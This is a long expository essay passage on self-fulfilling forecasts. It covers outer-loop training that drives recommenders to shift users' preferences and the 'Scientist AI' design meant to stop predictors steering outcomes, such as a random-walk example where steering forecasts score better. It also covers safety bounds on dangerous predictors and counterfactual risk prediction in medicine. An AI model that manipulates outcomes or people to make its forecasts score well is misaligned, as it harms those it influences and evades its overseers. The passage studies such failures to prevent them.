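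Swapping failed in the more realistic experiment, the simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later reused. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, with 20 runs for each method. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and made the mix of users shift faster, often until a single type remained. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60% showed this extra drift, and swapping did not noticeably reduce it. The researchers think the recommenders had grown too different, so one suited to its own users was wrong for the next set. They had built the opportunity to influence the data into the environment in all these experiments, so the results show that an outer loop can find such an opportunity but give little evidence of how often real systems offer one.

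Farquhar and colleagues later gave the outer loop a path-specific score, which reduced the drift in preferences. The long-horizon recommenders that Carroll and colleagues studied can cause such drift without an outer loop, because their own training objective rewards it.

A newspaper could restore the steering part with a routine search over settings. Suppose its engineers add λp² to the training penalty to discourage extreme forecasts, and choose the setting λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest squared error after publication. With the stop-gradient in place, each forecaster settles at

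p = 0.10/(0.4 + λ).

Setting λ to 0, 0.1 and 0.6 gives forecasts of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, with squared errors of 0.1875, 0.172 and 0.138. The search therefore selects ever larger values of λ and the forecast approaches 0, even though no single update rewarded the forecaster for calming depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues point out more generally that a search over learning algorithms, judged by accumulated score, will favour algorithms that optimise the score without a stop-gradient.

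Context swapping would not help here, because depositors react to the forecast before it is scored, within the same episode. The engineers would do better to compare settings on erased forecasts. That search would choose λ = 0.6 and return 0.10, even though every forecaster in it was trained on published forecasts.

### What the model learns

Even with every loop under control, the slope shows only how training changes the model's forecasts. At 0.25 the matching part is zero, whatever rule produced the forecast. One forecaster might copy last year's failure rate for similar banks, while another might work out how depositors will react and solve for the fixed point. While conditions stay the same, both forecast 0.25 and training cannot distinguish them. If the newspaper then loses half its readers, so that the bank fails with probability 0.10 + 0.3p, the first still forecasts 0.25 and 17.5%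 of banks fail, while the second correctly forecasts 0.143. A third forecaster might give 0.25 under familiar conditions and something different when it has an unusually large readership. Oesterheld and colleagues add this caveat to their own results, since a trained model may pursue a different objective on new predictions.

Recent experiments give some evidence on how closely behaviour follows the training objective. In the 2025 MONA experiments on one-step training, removing the reward for a multi-step scheme prevented the scheme, at least in the settings tested. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) is less reassuring. The researchers steered a language model's internal state towards good or bad while it read about visits to imaginary places, then let it choose between places. In most of the models, the choices depended on this hidden state separately from the text. In checkpoints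 of one model family, OLMo-2-32B, the dependence was small after supervised fine-tuning and arose mainly during *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one.

The experiment shows that a disposition can appear at a later training stage than the one whose objective a designer has analysed, although these choices are very different from bank forecasts and the experiment doesn't show a model steering anybody. For a forecaster built on a language model, supervised training on recorded outcomes may leave out the steering part, but a later stage may bring it back if people rate the forecasts after seeing what happened to the banks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore places requirements on the training process as well as on the finished predictor, and argues separately for the predictor's accuracy and its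 safety.

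## Training on a fixed record so that consequences never select the predictor

The predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is the *Scientist AI*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues first proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They call it disinterested because it is meant to understand the world without preferring one outcome to another. The 2025 version guarded against self-fulfilling forecasts mainly by asking a hypothetical question, such as what would happen if somebody immediately deleted the answer. The 2026 version gives the predictor a target that its forecasts cannot change, and uses separate code to determine what to publish.

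### The target and the ban

Training starts with a fixed set of n records, Dₙ, and a *prior*, P₀, which gives every possible world a probability before anyone looks at the records. A world includes the causal rules that produce its events, and simpler rules get more probability. Conditioning the prior on the records gives the *Bayesian posterior*,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

which is the probability of a statement y given a statement x and everything on record. The predictor, Q, approximates this number. Its training objective is zero only when Q agrees with the posterior on every question, so each question has one right answer, and that answer depends only on the prior and the records.

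Before training, developers rewrite their raw text to separate facts from claims. If a newspaper wrote in May that a bank was unsound, the developers record that the newspaper wrote this in May, and the predictor has to estimate whether the bank was unsound. This is supposed to keep the predictor from imitating the people who wrote the text, some of whom were lying or trying to start a bank run.

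The second part of the design bans rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a predictor at any point in training because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of publishing its answers. The ban also covers choosing between saved versions of a model (checkpoints). It would therefore rule out the newspaper's search over settings, in which engineers kept whichever forecaster had the lowest squared error after publication. They could compare versions only on the fixed records. They could not use even the outcomes of erased forecasts, which no reader influenced, until the next training run.

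### One predictor, many questions

The published number has its own variable, Q̃, separate from the predictor's answer. To learn the effect of publishing q, one queries the predictor for Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)). Because this is an intervention, it may change the predictor's beliefs about the future but should not change its beliefs about the past. For example, the predictor may treat an observed published value of 0.50 as evidence of bad loans, but it should not infer bad loans from do(Q̃ = 0.50).

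This separation removes the reason for a dishonest forecast. Suppose the question fixes the printed number at q, and squared error measures the predictor's answer a. The expected penalty is

h(q)(1 − h(q)) + (a − h(q))².

The predictor controls only a, so its best answer is h(q). The score-seeking forecaster announced 0 because its prediction about the bank also calmed the depositors. Here a different number affects the depositors, so lowering a does not calm them.

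| If the newspaper prints | Answer for the original bank | Answer for the weaker bank |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The same predictor gives either the no-influence forecast, 0.10, or the fixed point, 0.25, depending on the question. The user chooses the baseline when asking, whereas a counterfactual oracle or a path-specific objective fixes it during training. A harbour master can ask about one missing bulletin and a ministry about a country without bulletins, using the same system.

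The question must specify what the newspaper prints. Otherwise, the answer is an average over the forecasts the predictor expects the newspaper might print, which isn't what the questioner wanted to know. If the prior is uniform over forecasts between 0 and 1 and no records suggest otherwise, that average is 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.40.

### The code that decides what to publish

The researchers call the surrounding code the *scaffold*. To publish a forecast, it looks for a number that the predictor would still give after taking its publication into account:

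q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)).

For the original bank this is 0.25, so the design publishes the fixed point. The loop that earlier designs had to remove from training still exists, but now in code that people can read.

If there are several solutions, the scaffold selects one using explicit, audited rules. For the curved bank, with fixed points at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90, a rule that selects the lowest predicted risk of failure would publish 0.10. Under ordinary retraining, the fixed point selected depended on where the forecaster started.

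If there is no solution, the scaffold can publish the number closest to a solution, but closeness shouldn't be the only criterion. In the social-distancing case, officials act only on forecasts above one half, so a forecast of 0.50 leads to an outbreak and misses by 0.50, while a forecast of 0.51 prevents the outbreak and misses by 0.51. Choosing the forecast with the smaller miss would mean publishing 0.50 and allowing the outbreak.

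Before publishing a forecast q, the scaffold also runs a check that the researchers call the *guardrail*. Designers name a harmful event, such as the bank's failure in the newspaper example. The predictor estimates how likely the event is if the newspaper prints q and if it prints nothing, which is the no-influence forecast. The scaffold withholds q if printing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by at least a set threshold. Printing 0.25 about the original bank raises the odds of failure from 1:9 to 1:3, a rise of 1.10 in log-odds. Printing 0.75 about the weaker bank raises them from 3:7 to 3:1, a rise of 1.95. With a threshold of 1.5, the newspaper would print 0.25 about the original bank and nothing about the weaker one.

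This check assumes that leaving the forecast blank is the cautious option, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose that depositors react to a blank as they would to a forecast of 0.30. The weaker bank then fails with probability 0.48 after a blank. Printing 0.75 raises the log-odds of failure by only 1.18, so the newspaper prints the forecast, and the probability of failure rises to 0.75. The more a blank frightens depositors, the more damage a forecast can do and still pass the check.

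### Swapping equally probable futures

The ban on consequence-based selection applies to how people write the training code. The researchers also want a mathematical property that shows when a predictor or training process favours some outcomes over others. They call this property *consequence-invariance* and define it through swaps of possible futures.

A permitted swap, σ, matches every possible world with another one, leaves the past unchanged, and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, suppose banks A and B have identical records, and the prior gives any future the same probability as the future in which the two banks trade places. Exchanging what happens to A and B, along with the forecasts printed about them, is then a permitted swap.

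A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every permitted swap and every question that the predictor can answer in both forms. It has to give the same probability that A fails if the newspaper prints 0.25 about A as that B fails if the newspaper prints 0.25 about B. A predictor that answered 0.25 for A and 0.20 for B would be treating two banks differently although nothing on record distinguishes them. That might be an innocent error, but it is also what one would expect from a predictor that wanted B to survive.

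The posterior has this property, and the proof is short. By definition,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ).

The records are in the past, so the swap doesn't change them, and σDₙ = Dₙ. The numerator is therefore the prior probability of the swapped version of "y and x and Dₙ", which equals P₀(y and x and Dₙ) because swaps preserve prior probabilities. The same reasoning applies to the denominator, so the ratio is Pₙ(y | x).

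A partly trained predictor will make asymmetric errors, so the researchers require invariance of the training process rather than of the predictor. The objective must give a predictor and its swapped version the same score, and the probability of an update from one predictor to another must stay the same when both are swapped. They argue that an objective that rewards outcomes would fail this test. Suppose it scores one predictor above an equally accurate one only because the first makes A survive instead of B. If A and B were swapped, its ranking would reverse, whereas an invariant objective would keep the same ranking.

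### A forecast that moves a walker

The paper's main example shows what invariance excludes. A walker moves along a line of whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, which may depend on the walker's position. The walker then steps right with that probability, or with probability 1/4 if the forecast is lower than 1/4 and 3/4 if it is higher than 3/4. (The printed formula gives the probability of a step to the left. This looks like a slip, because the paper's next claim fails under it.) Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is therefore a fixed point.

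Suppose a predictor publishes 3/4 whenever the walker is left of position 3 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. The walker drifts to 3 and stays close to it. All these forecasts are correct, so checking them against outcomes would not reveal the steering. The steering predictor would even score better, because a correct forecast of 3/4 has an expected squared error of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for a correct forecast of 1/2. Engineers who kept the checkpoint with the best live accuracy would therefore choose the steering predictor. The ban rules out this kind of selection.

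Now let the walker be at 0 when the predictor goes into use. One permitted swap is a mirror that exchanges left and right in every future and turns each published forecast q into 1 − q. It preserves the prior if the prior treats all published forecasts as equally likely. Invariance then requires the forecast of a step right from position z to equal the forecast of a step left from position −z. If b(z) is the forecast of a step right minus one half, this means that

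b(−z) = −b(z).

The predictor that steers towards 3 has b = 1/4 at both 1 and −1, so it breaks the rule. An invariant predictor can pull the walker towards 3 only if it pulls equally hard towards −3 on the other side.

The predictor may still pull the walker towards 0, because the mirror leaves 0 where it is. A predictor that publishes 3/4 on the left of 0, 1/4 on the right and 1/2 at 0 itself satisfies the equation. Under it, the walker spends a third of its time exactly at 0 and almost four fifths within one step of it. Without steering, the walker would typically be about ten steps away after a hundred. The paper acknowledges this limit. The mirror has to leave the past unchanged, so the unprotected position must be wherever the walker is when the predictor goes into use. In this example, therefore, invariance does not stop a predictor from keeping the world as it is.

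### Limits of the definition

The protection's strength depends on how many swaps the predictor's questions can express. Suppose that when the newspaper prints nothing, the original bank fails if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.10. Exchanging the lowest tenth of the numbers with the highest tenth is a permitted swap, and it turns "the bank fails" into "the number is above 0.90". If the predictor can't answer questions about that number, the swap doesn't constrain its forecasts for the bank. The researchers call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

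Invariance also doesn't imply accuracy. A predictor that answers one half to every question is invariant, and swapping banks A and B would not detect a predictor that understated both risks equally.

Invariance is relative to the prior. The researchers note in the walker example that if the prior were certain from the start about which forecasts the predictor would publish, the posterior would be invariant whatever those forecasts were. A prior that took steering towards 3 for granted would pass that steering on to the posterior without violating invariance. A reader of the LessWrong post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected to the 2025 proposal, arguing that the equivalent of persistent goals can arise wherever a system's model of the world differs from reality, even if the system has no hidden goals. Invariance answers part of this objection because it prevents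 training from favouring one of several equally probable futures, but it doesn't help when the prior is skewed in the wrong way.

The construction also has gaps. The researchers say that invariant training is hard to test or certify from a system's outputs, and that they may eventually want a weaker requirement. They have not worked out exactly how the ban relates to the mathematical property. The paper's formal language does not cover questions containing do(Q̃ = q), and the researchers leave the stricter treatment to later work. They specify what the rewriting of raw text has to achieve but give no completed algorithm for it.

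### What a record can teach about silence

A fixed record may not contain the answer to the question about silence. If the newspaper has always printed 0.25 and a quarter of the banks have failed, the three response functions from the discussion of path-specific objectives still fit equally well: 0.10 + 0.6p, 0.20 + 0.2p, and a constant 0.25. If the prior gives each of them one third, the posterior does too. Its answer for a printed forecast of q is

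0.183 + 0.267q.

The fixed point is still 0.25, so the published forecast will be right. But the posterior estimate for when the newspaper publishes no forecast is 0.183, while the true value for the original bank is 0.10. The estimate is justified by the record, but it is inaccurate as a no-influence forecast because the newspaper has never been silent.

An undated forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, makes a general version of this objection, arguing that a system can't learn what causes what from associations alone, without either causal assumptions or actions of its own. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually precede effects and that people are usually right when they call something a cause. Neither assumption distinguishes the three response functions in the bank example. The 2026 paper suggests a better remedy, which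 is to deliberately create small opportunities for forecasts to influence outcomes and add the results to the training data. If the newspaper leaves 50 forecasts blank at random and five of those banks fail, the posterior probability of failure when no forecast is printed drops from 0.183 to about 0.117. This uses random erasure again, but the blanks now provide evidence about depositors instead of being the only cases that count towards a reward.

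The researchers also describe an objective that keeps learning about the record separate from forecasting:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past contains the predictor's explanations of the record, such as how strongly depositors react to forecasts, and Q_future contains its predictions. The predictions use the explanations, but the stop-gradient, sg, prevents errors in the predictions from changing the explanations.

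The weaker bank shows what could go wrong without the stop-gradient. Suppose the model estimates that printing q raises the chance of failure by sq, with s = 0.6, and learns to forecast from outcomes simulated using that estimate. If the newspaper prints 0.75, the simulated bank fails with probability 0.75, and the best possible expected squared error is 0.1875. If s were 0.9, the simulated bank would fail with probability 0.975, and the error would be about 0.024. Training on the forecasts would therefore push s upwards, making the simulated depositors more nervous because their behaviour is then easier to predict. The stop-gradient prevents this, so only the record can change s. The researchers call the split objective sufficient for the ban, but have not yet analysed whether it makes training consequence-invariant in the formal sense.

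### When published forecasts join the next record

The ban applies to one training run at a time. Once the newspaper has published its forecasts and seen what happened, it may add the results to the record for the next run as ordinary observations. Allowing this is reasonable, since a predictor that never learned from recent events would soon be useless, but it raises several problems.

The new record has to include what the newspaper printed. If it includes only the fact that a quarter of these banks failed, the next predictor can't tell that the forecasts contributed, and may well answer 0.25 when asked for the failure rate with no forecast printed. Even a complete record can be uninformative, because the scaffold decides which cases to publish. Under the guardrail threshold of 1.5, the newspaper always prints a forecast about the original kind of bank and never about the weaker kind. The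 record then shows a 25% failure rate with forecasts and 30% without. It contains no ordinary bank without a forecast and no weak bank with one, so it can't show how much of either rate the forecasts caused. The newspaper needs to withhold some forecasts at random in cases where the guardrail would let it print them.

Retraining also adds outcomes to the record that were still in the future when the first predictor was trained. A permitted swap leaves everything on record unchanged, so the swaps that protected last year's outcomes no longer apply to them. Suppose the first predictor made a lopsided error that happened to push the walker towards 3. The second predictor starts with the walker near 3 and a record in which forecasts led it there. Training doesn't push the second predictor to undo this, and the mirror that restricts it is now at the walker's new position.

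Selection can also happen between generations of predictors. The paper's introduction rules out letting deployment outcomes shape the choice of future predictors, but a publisher will be tempted to keep the kind of predictor whose forecasts came true and replace the kind whose forecasts didn't. In the walker example, that would favour steering over successive generations. The mathematics cannot prevent this. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on a separate paper by Bengio and colleagues about the guardrail, makes a related point about the wider Scientist AI proposal of 2025. It argues that the safety guarantee covers only the predictor without scaffolding, and that keeping to that boundary is a matter of governance.

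### The safety bound and the objections to it

The researchers are also concerned with harms much larger than a bank failure, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, and with training that passes through a dangerous predictor on its way to the posterior. They sort predictors into bands with about the same training loss, and prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

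R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

For R, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor screening a mental-health chatbot, where harming 100 users takes 100 wrongly approved replies to each. If a predictor had a 1% chance of making each error, and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small only because the example treats the errors as independent. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone,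 could produce all of them. If one predictor in a thousand held that belief, at least one in a thousand would be dangerous. The paper's appendix allows for a similar possibility, that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the training loss is insensitive to the errors that matter.

For C, the argument is that training has no signal pointing towards harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. This seems the stronger half of the argument, and it is where the ban and consequence-invariance matter most. It does not cover a run on a fragile bank, which a single honest forecast can start. Only the guardrail protects against that, and it relies on the same predictor's estimates.

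Critics of the 2025 proposal also doubt that anyone would use it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that can't seek information will lag behind those that can, and that its answer to a question about how to cure cancer might include building an agent to do it. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports doubts that the approach would be technically solid in practice or arrive in time to matter. He adds that Bengio now believes developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

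The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes testing the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by training many predictors from random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would show that the claim is false for that group, but finding none would not prove the claim, because the search could have missed some.

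## Predicting medical and policy risk under a stated intervention

Suppose patients of a certain kind have a 30% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years if they take no medicine, and a drug halves this. Doctors have been giving the drug to 80% of them, so 18% of these patients in the records had heart attacks (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30%). A model fitted to the records will predict an 18% risk for the next such patient. A doctor who reads this as a low risk and withholds the drug leaves the patient with a risk of 30%.

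The 18% is a correct forecast for a patient whom doctors treat as they have treated the others, but the doctor needed one for a patient who gets no drug. Medical statisticians call this task *prediction under interventions*, or counterfactual prediction. They state the treatment, then estimate the risk under it, much as a user of the Scientist AI states what the newspaper prints. They mostly use ordinary statistical models fitted to health records.

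Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity and Potential Outcomes* describes a case, based on a study from Pittsburgh, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did better than other patients. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they would have sent home the asthmatics. The usual test of accuracy on held-back records would not have revealed the problem, because hospitals had treated the asthmatics in those records the same way.

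### Four risks for one patient

A model's *estimand* is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. Suppose Y is 1 if the patient has a heart attack, X is what the doctor knows about the patient at the time of the forecast, and Yᵃ is the outcome the patient would have under treatment a, where a is 0 for no drug and 1 for the drug. The doctor needs P(Y⁰ = 1 | X), which is 0.30, and perhaps P(Y¹ = 1 | X), which is 0.15, but the ordinary model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), which is 0.18.

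In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) adapted a framework that the European Medicines Agency published for clinical trials, and distinguished four ways for a forecast to deal with treatment that starts after the forecast is made. Their own example is a Dutch study of 2,045 people starting dialysis, where the event is death within ten years and the treatment is a kidney transplant. During the study, 749 patients received a transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant. The heart-attack column below assumes that patients who get the drug start it at once.

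| Strategy | What it estimates | Heart-attack example | 50-year-old starting dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Risk of the event, treated or not | 18% | 43% |
| Composite | Risk of the event or of starting treatment | 86% | 95% |
| While untreated | Risk of the event before any treatment | 6% | 34% |
| Hypothetical | Risk if nobody were treated | 30% | 59–62% |

All four numbers can be right for the same patient. A patient who asks about her chance of surviving ten years, given that she may get a kidney, should be given the 43% figure. Someone planning dialysis clinics may care more about the 5% who will still be alive and without a transplant. But the first three numbers hold only where doctors keep treating patients as they did in the study. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore argue that only the hypothetical risk can inform the decision to start the treatment, because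 acting on any of the others changes the pattern of treatment on which that number depends.

Analysts often *censor* patients at treatment, meaning they stop counting follow-up on the day treatment starts. Others include treatment as a variable in the model and set it to "none" when they make a forecast. Both are ways of estimating the hypothetical risk, not additional strategies. In their simple form, they are valid only if doctors chose whom to treat based on starting characteristics already in the model. Van Geloven and colleagues think this is implausible in most health care, because doctors also react to how a patient's illness develops.

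They also cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. Five of the models censored patients at transplant, and none of those five studies explained how this changed the meaning of the predicted risk. Three models counted deaths after a transplant, and three left out everyone who got one. The other five studies didn't report how they handled transplants, so a patient can't know what risk their models predict.

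### What the records have to satisfy

We never observe the same patient both with and without the drug. If doctors treat 800 of 1,000 patients, the untreated risk of those 800 has to be estimated from the other 200. This estimate is valid under three conditions.

*Consistency* means that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is the one the patient would have had under the strategy "no treatment". This fails if "untreated" covers several different things, such as patients who refused the drug and patients who bought it elsewhere, which is one reason epidemiologists demand well-specified interventions. Van Geloven and colleagues add that it also fails if people would behave differently on learning that no treatment was available, as depositors may when they notice a blank space in the newspaper.

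*Exchangeability* means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those whom doctors treated and those whom they didn't would have had the same risk without treatment. Suppose that half of the 1,000 patients are severe cases, with an untreated risk of 40%, and half are mild cases, with a risk of 20%. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 70% of the mild ones. The average untreated risk is still 30%, and doctors still treat 80% of patients. (The ordinary model now gives 17.5%, because the drug goes more often to the patients whose risk it reduces most.) But the 200 untreated patients are 150 mild cases and 50 severe ones, who have 30 + 20 = 50 heart attacks, a rate of 25%. Analysts can correct this if the records include severity, but otherwise they can't tell from the data that 25% is too low.

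*Positivity* means that patients of every recorded kind had some chance of going untreated. If doctors had given the drug to every severe case, the records would contain no untreated severe cases, and forecasting their risk without the drug would be guesswork. If doctors had treated 99% of the severe cases, the forecast would be almost as unreliable, because five untreated patients would have to represent 500. One more heart attack among those five would raise the estimate for severe cases by 20 percentage points and the overall estimate by 10. Analysts can sometimes restore positivity by forecasting over a shorter period, for example if all patients of some kind have started treatment by the end of the first year.

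Analysts can check their data for violations of positivity, but they cannot test exchangeability and have to judge it from what they know about how doctors made their decisions.

### Weights, averages and a combination of the two

*Inverse-probability weighting* gives each untreated patient extra weight to stand in for similar patients whom doctors treated. A mild case had a 30% chance of going untreated, so each untreated mild case gets a weight of 1/0.30, or 3.33. A severe case had a 10% chance, so each untreated severe case gets a weight of 10.

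| | Untreated patients | Their heart attacks | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 150 | 30 | 3.33 | 500 | 100 |
| Severe | 50 | 20 | 10 | 500 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | | 1,000 | 300 |

The weighted rate is 300 in 1,000, or 30%, which is the true untreated risk. The same method applied to the treated patients, with weights of 1/0.70 and 1/0.90, gives 15%.

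The *g-formula* is the same adjustment that recovered 0.10 for the bank from forecasts that editors had held back, but it adjusts for severity instead of a financial crisis. It takes the untreated patients' risks at the two severity levels, 20% and 40%, and averages them over all 1,000 patients, treated or not, which again gives 30%.

With only two groups of patients, both methods are simple arithmetic. With dozens of characteristics, weighting needs a model of how doctors chose whom to treat, and the g-formula needs a model of how characteristics affect the outcome. Either model can be wrong. A *doubly robust* method combines the two models by taking the outcome model's forecast for every patient and adding the weighted average of that model's errors among the untreated.

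Suppose the outcome model leaves out severity and forecasts 25% for everybody, but the weights are right. The forecast is 5 points too high for mild cases and 15 points too low for severe ones. After weighting, each group counts for half, so the average correction is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 15 = 5 points, and the estimate is 30%. If instead the outcome model is right but the analysts give everyone a weight of 5, the model's errors average zero in each group, so the estimate is still 30%. If both models leave out severity, the estimate is 25%. Double robustness therefore protects against one badly specified model. It offers much less protection against a confounder missing from the records, since neither model can use it.

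A clinical trial can supply part of the answer. If a trial has shown that the drug halves the risk, and 80% of patients took it, the untreated risk r must satisfy

r × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18,

so r is 0.30. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, discuss a method by Xu and colleagues that corrects risk models with outside estimates of this kind, and call it pragmatic and promising. It relies on the trial's result holding for the patients in the records. In the version with mild and severe cases, the same correction gives 0.175/0.6, or about 29%, because it ignores the link between severity and treatment. Applied to each group separately, it would give exactly 20% and 40%.

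### Treatment that can start at any visit

Patients usually see their doctors more than once, and a doctor may start treatment after a bad test result. Suppose a woman had a 0.9 chance of staying untreated in the first year. Her blood pressure then rose, and her chance of staying untreated in the second year was 0.3. If she remained untreated in both years, her weight is 1/(0.9 × 0.3), or about 3.7. Analysts can't just add the later blood pressure to the forecasting model, because the doctor doesn't know it when making the forecast.

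The g-formula predicts risk under an intervention by simulation, as *Hypothetical blood-pressure-lowering interventions and risk of stroke and dementia* describes. The researchers fit models of how each patient's characteristics change over time, and models of stroke and death. They draw 10,000 simulated people from the real participants and use the models to simulate each person's characteristics over time. Where the intervention fixes a value, such as blood pressure, they replace the simulated value with the required one. They then calculate each person's risk.

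Such a simulation involves many models, any of which might be wrong. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* describes a useful check: simulating risk under the treatments people actually received and comparing it with the observed risk. A mismatch shows that at least one model is wrong, but the check provides little evidence about unrecorded confounders even when the risks match.

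Even a randomised trial may need these methods, since patients can stop taking the drug they were assigned. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* estimates the risk of death if everyone had stayed on the cancer drug brigatinib, and if everyone had stayed on crizotinib. Patients who stopped their assigned drug may have differed from those who stayed on it, so the paper analyses each arm of the trial as if it were a separate observational study.

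### Checking a forecast of something that didn't happen

Developers normally test a model by comparing its forecasts with what happened to patients outside the training data. In the example with mild and severe cases, 17.5% of patients had heart attacks, so a forecast of 17.5% for everyone has an expected squared error of 0.144, while the correct untreated risk of 30% has one of 0.160. The forecast that is worse for the doctor's purpose therefore has the lower error. If nobody took the drug, the errors would be 0.226 and 0.210, and the correct forecast would have the lower one.

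*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) shows how to estimate the second pair of errors from data in which some people were treated. The methods are the same as before, except that the squared error replaces the heart attack as the outcome. An analyst can weight the errors of untreated patients, model the errors from patients' characteristics, or combine the two. These methods work even if the forecasting model is wrong, so a hospital can use them to test a model that somebody else built for another purpose.

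In a simulation where about half the people started treatment, an ordinary regression had an average squared error of 2.9 against the observed outcomes, and a weighted regression that targeted the untreated outcome had 5.5. Against the outcomes everyone would have had without treatment, which are known in a simulation, the errors were 3.6 and 1.0. The weighted estimate of error recovered these last two figures using only the observed outcomes. A developer who compared the models by their unweighted error on observed outcomes would have picked the wrong one for predicting untreated outcomes. The same problem affects any setting that developers tune this way on held-back data.

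Another common shortcut is to test the forecast only on patients who went untreated. In the example, they had a rate of 25%, so the correct forecast of 30% would look too high. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, call this the subset approach and offer a replacement for outcomes that unfold over time. They censor patients in the test data when they depart from the strategy being evaluated, then weight the remaining patients to represent everyone. The weights have to come from the test data because doctors there may have treated patients differently from the doctors in the training data.

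In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, the subset approach made a correct model's forecasts for people who never start treatment look wrong, and their own method did not. When they deliberately broke the assumptions, their method also gave biased results, but it was closer to the truth than the subset approach in 58 of 64 comparisons under one family of simulations. They cite a review that found that none of 13 studies of prediction under interventions had tested how well the forecasts performed.

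### Two applications: statins and liver transplants

American guidelines recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, for certain people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 7.5%. The threshold refers to risk without statins, but many people in the studies used to build risk models started taking them during follow-up. Boyer and colleagues set out to predict risk if nobody started a statin for ten years. They used the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, which recruited 6,814 people aged 45 to 84 in six American communities, and selected 4,149 who had no history of statin use or cardiovascular disease and otherwise met the guideline's criteria. There were 288 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from coronary disease in this group.

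Two models used the same predictors, including age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The ordinary model ignored statin use, while the weighted model censored people when they started a statin and weighted those who remained. The ordinary model had the smaller squared error on the observed outcomes, 0.069 against 0.072. But on a doubly robust estimate of the error in a population without statins, the weighted model did better, with 0.087 against 0.090. The ordinary model also generally underestimated the risk without statins, which matters for people near a treatment threshold.

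The gain of 0.003 is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.005. The three ways of estimating the error also disagreed by more than chance would easily explain, so at least one of the models behind them was probably wrong, as Boyer and colleagues acknowledge. They also guessed when people started statins by drawing a random month between two examinations, and for simplicity they dropped people who left the study or first died of something else. The example shows that the correction can change which model looks better, but it's weak evidence about how much patients would gain.

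Keogh and van Geloven used American transplant records, where the two strategies differ far more. The records covered 43,190 people who joined the liver waiting list between January 2014 and April 2019. The predicted event was death or removal from the list because the patient had become too ill. They fitted models on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%. The mean predicted risk over three years was 54.1% if patients never got a transplant and 11.7% if they got one immediately.

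The forecasts were about right on average. Without a transplant, the ratio of estimated actual risk to forecast risk was 0.98, and with one it was 1.06. But the models were much better at ranking patients by one risk than by the other. Take two patients, one of whom has the event before the other. The model gave the higher risk to the right patient about 75% of the time for the strategy without a transplant, and 56% of the time for the strategy with one, where guessing would give 50%. So the forecasts could help a hospital find the patients in most danger while they wait, but they say little about who will do best with a new liver. (They are also forecasts for one patient at a time. A policy of giving everyone a transplant now would run out of livers.)

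### Child-welfare calls

Public agencies face the same problem when their decisions are meant to prevent the outcome that a model predicts. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 30,000 calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether to open an investigation or "screen out" the call. The records held over 1,000 details about each call and the people involved. The predicted outcome was another report to the hotline within six months. Earlier work had predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home, but placement is observed only in cases that workers investigate, so it can't show the risk without an investigation.

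The researchers trained one model on all calls and another only on calls that workers had screened out. The first model estimates the risk under the agency's past decisions, and the second is meant to estimate the risk if nobody investigates. The first model looked better against the observed outcomes, and the two looked about equal on the screened-out calls alone. The second model did better on the doubly robust test, which represents all the calls. That test also showed that the first model underestimated the risk in cases where an investigation had helped.

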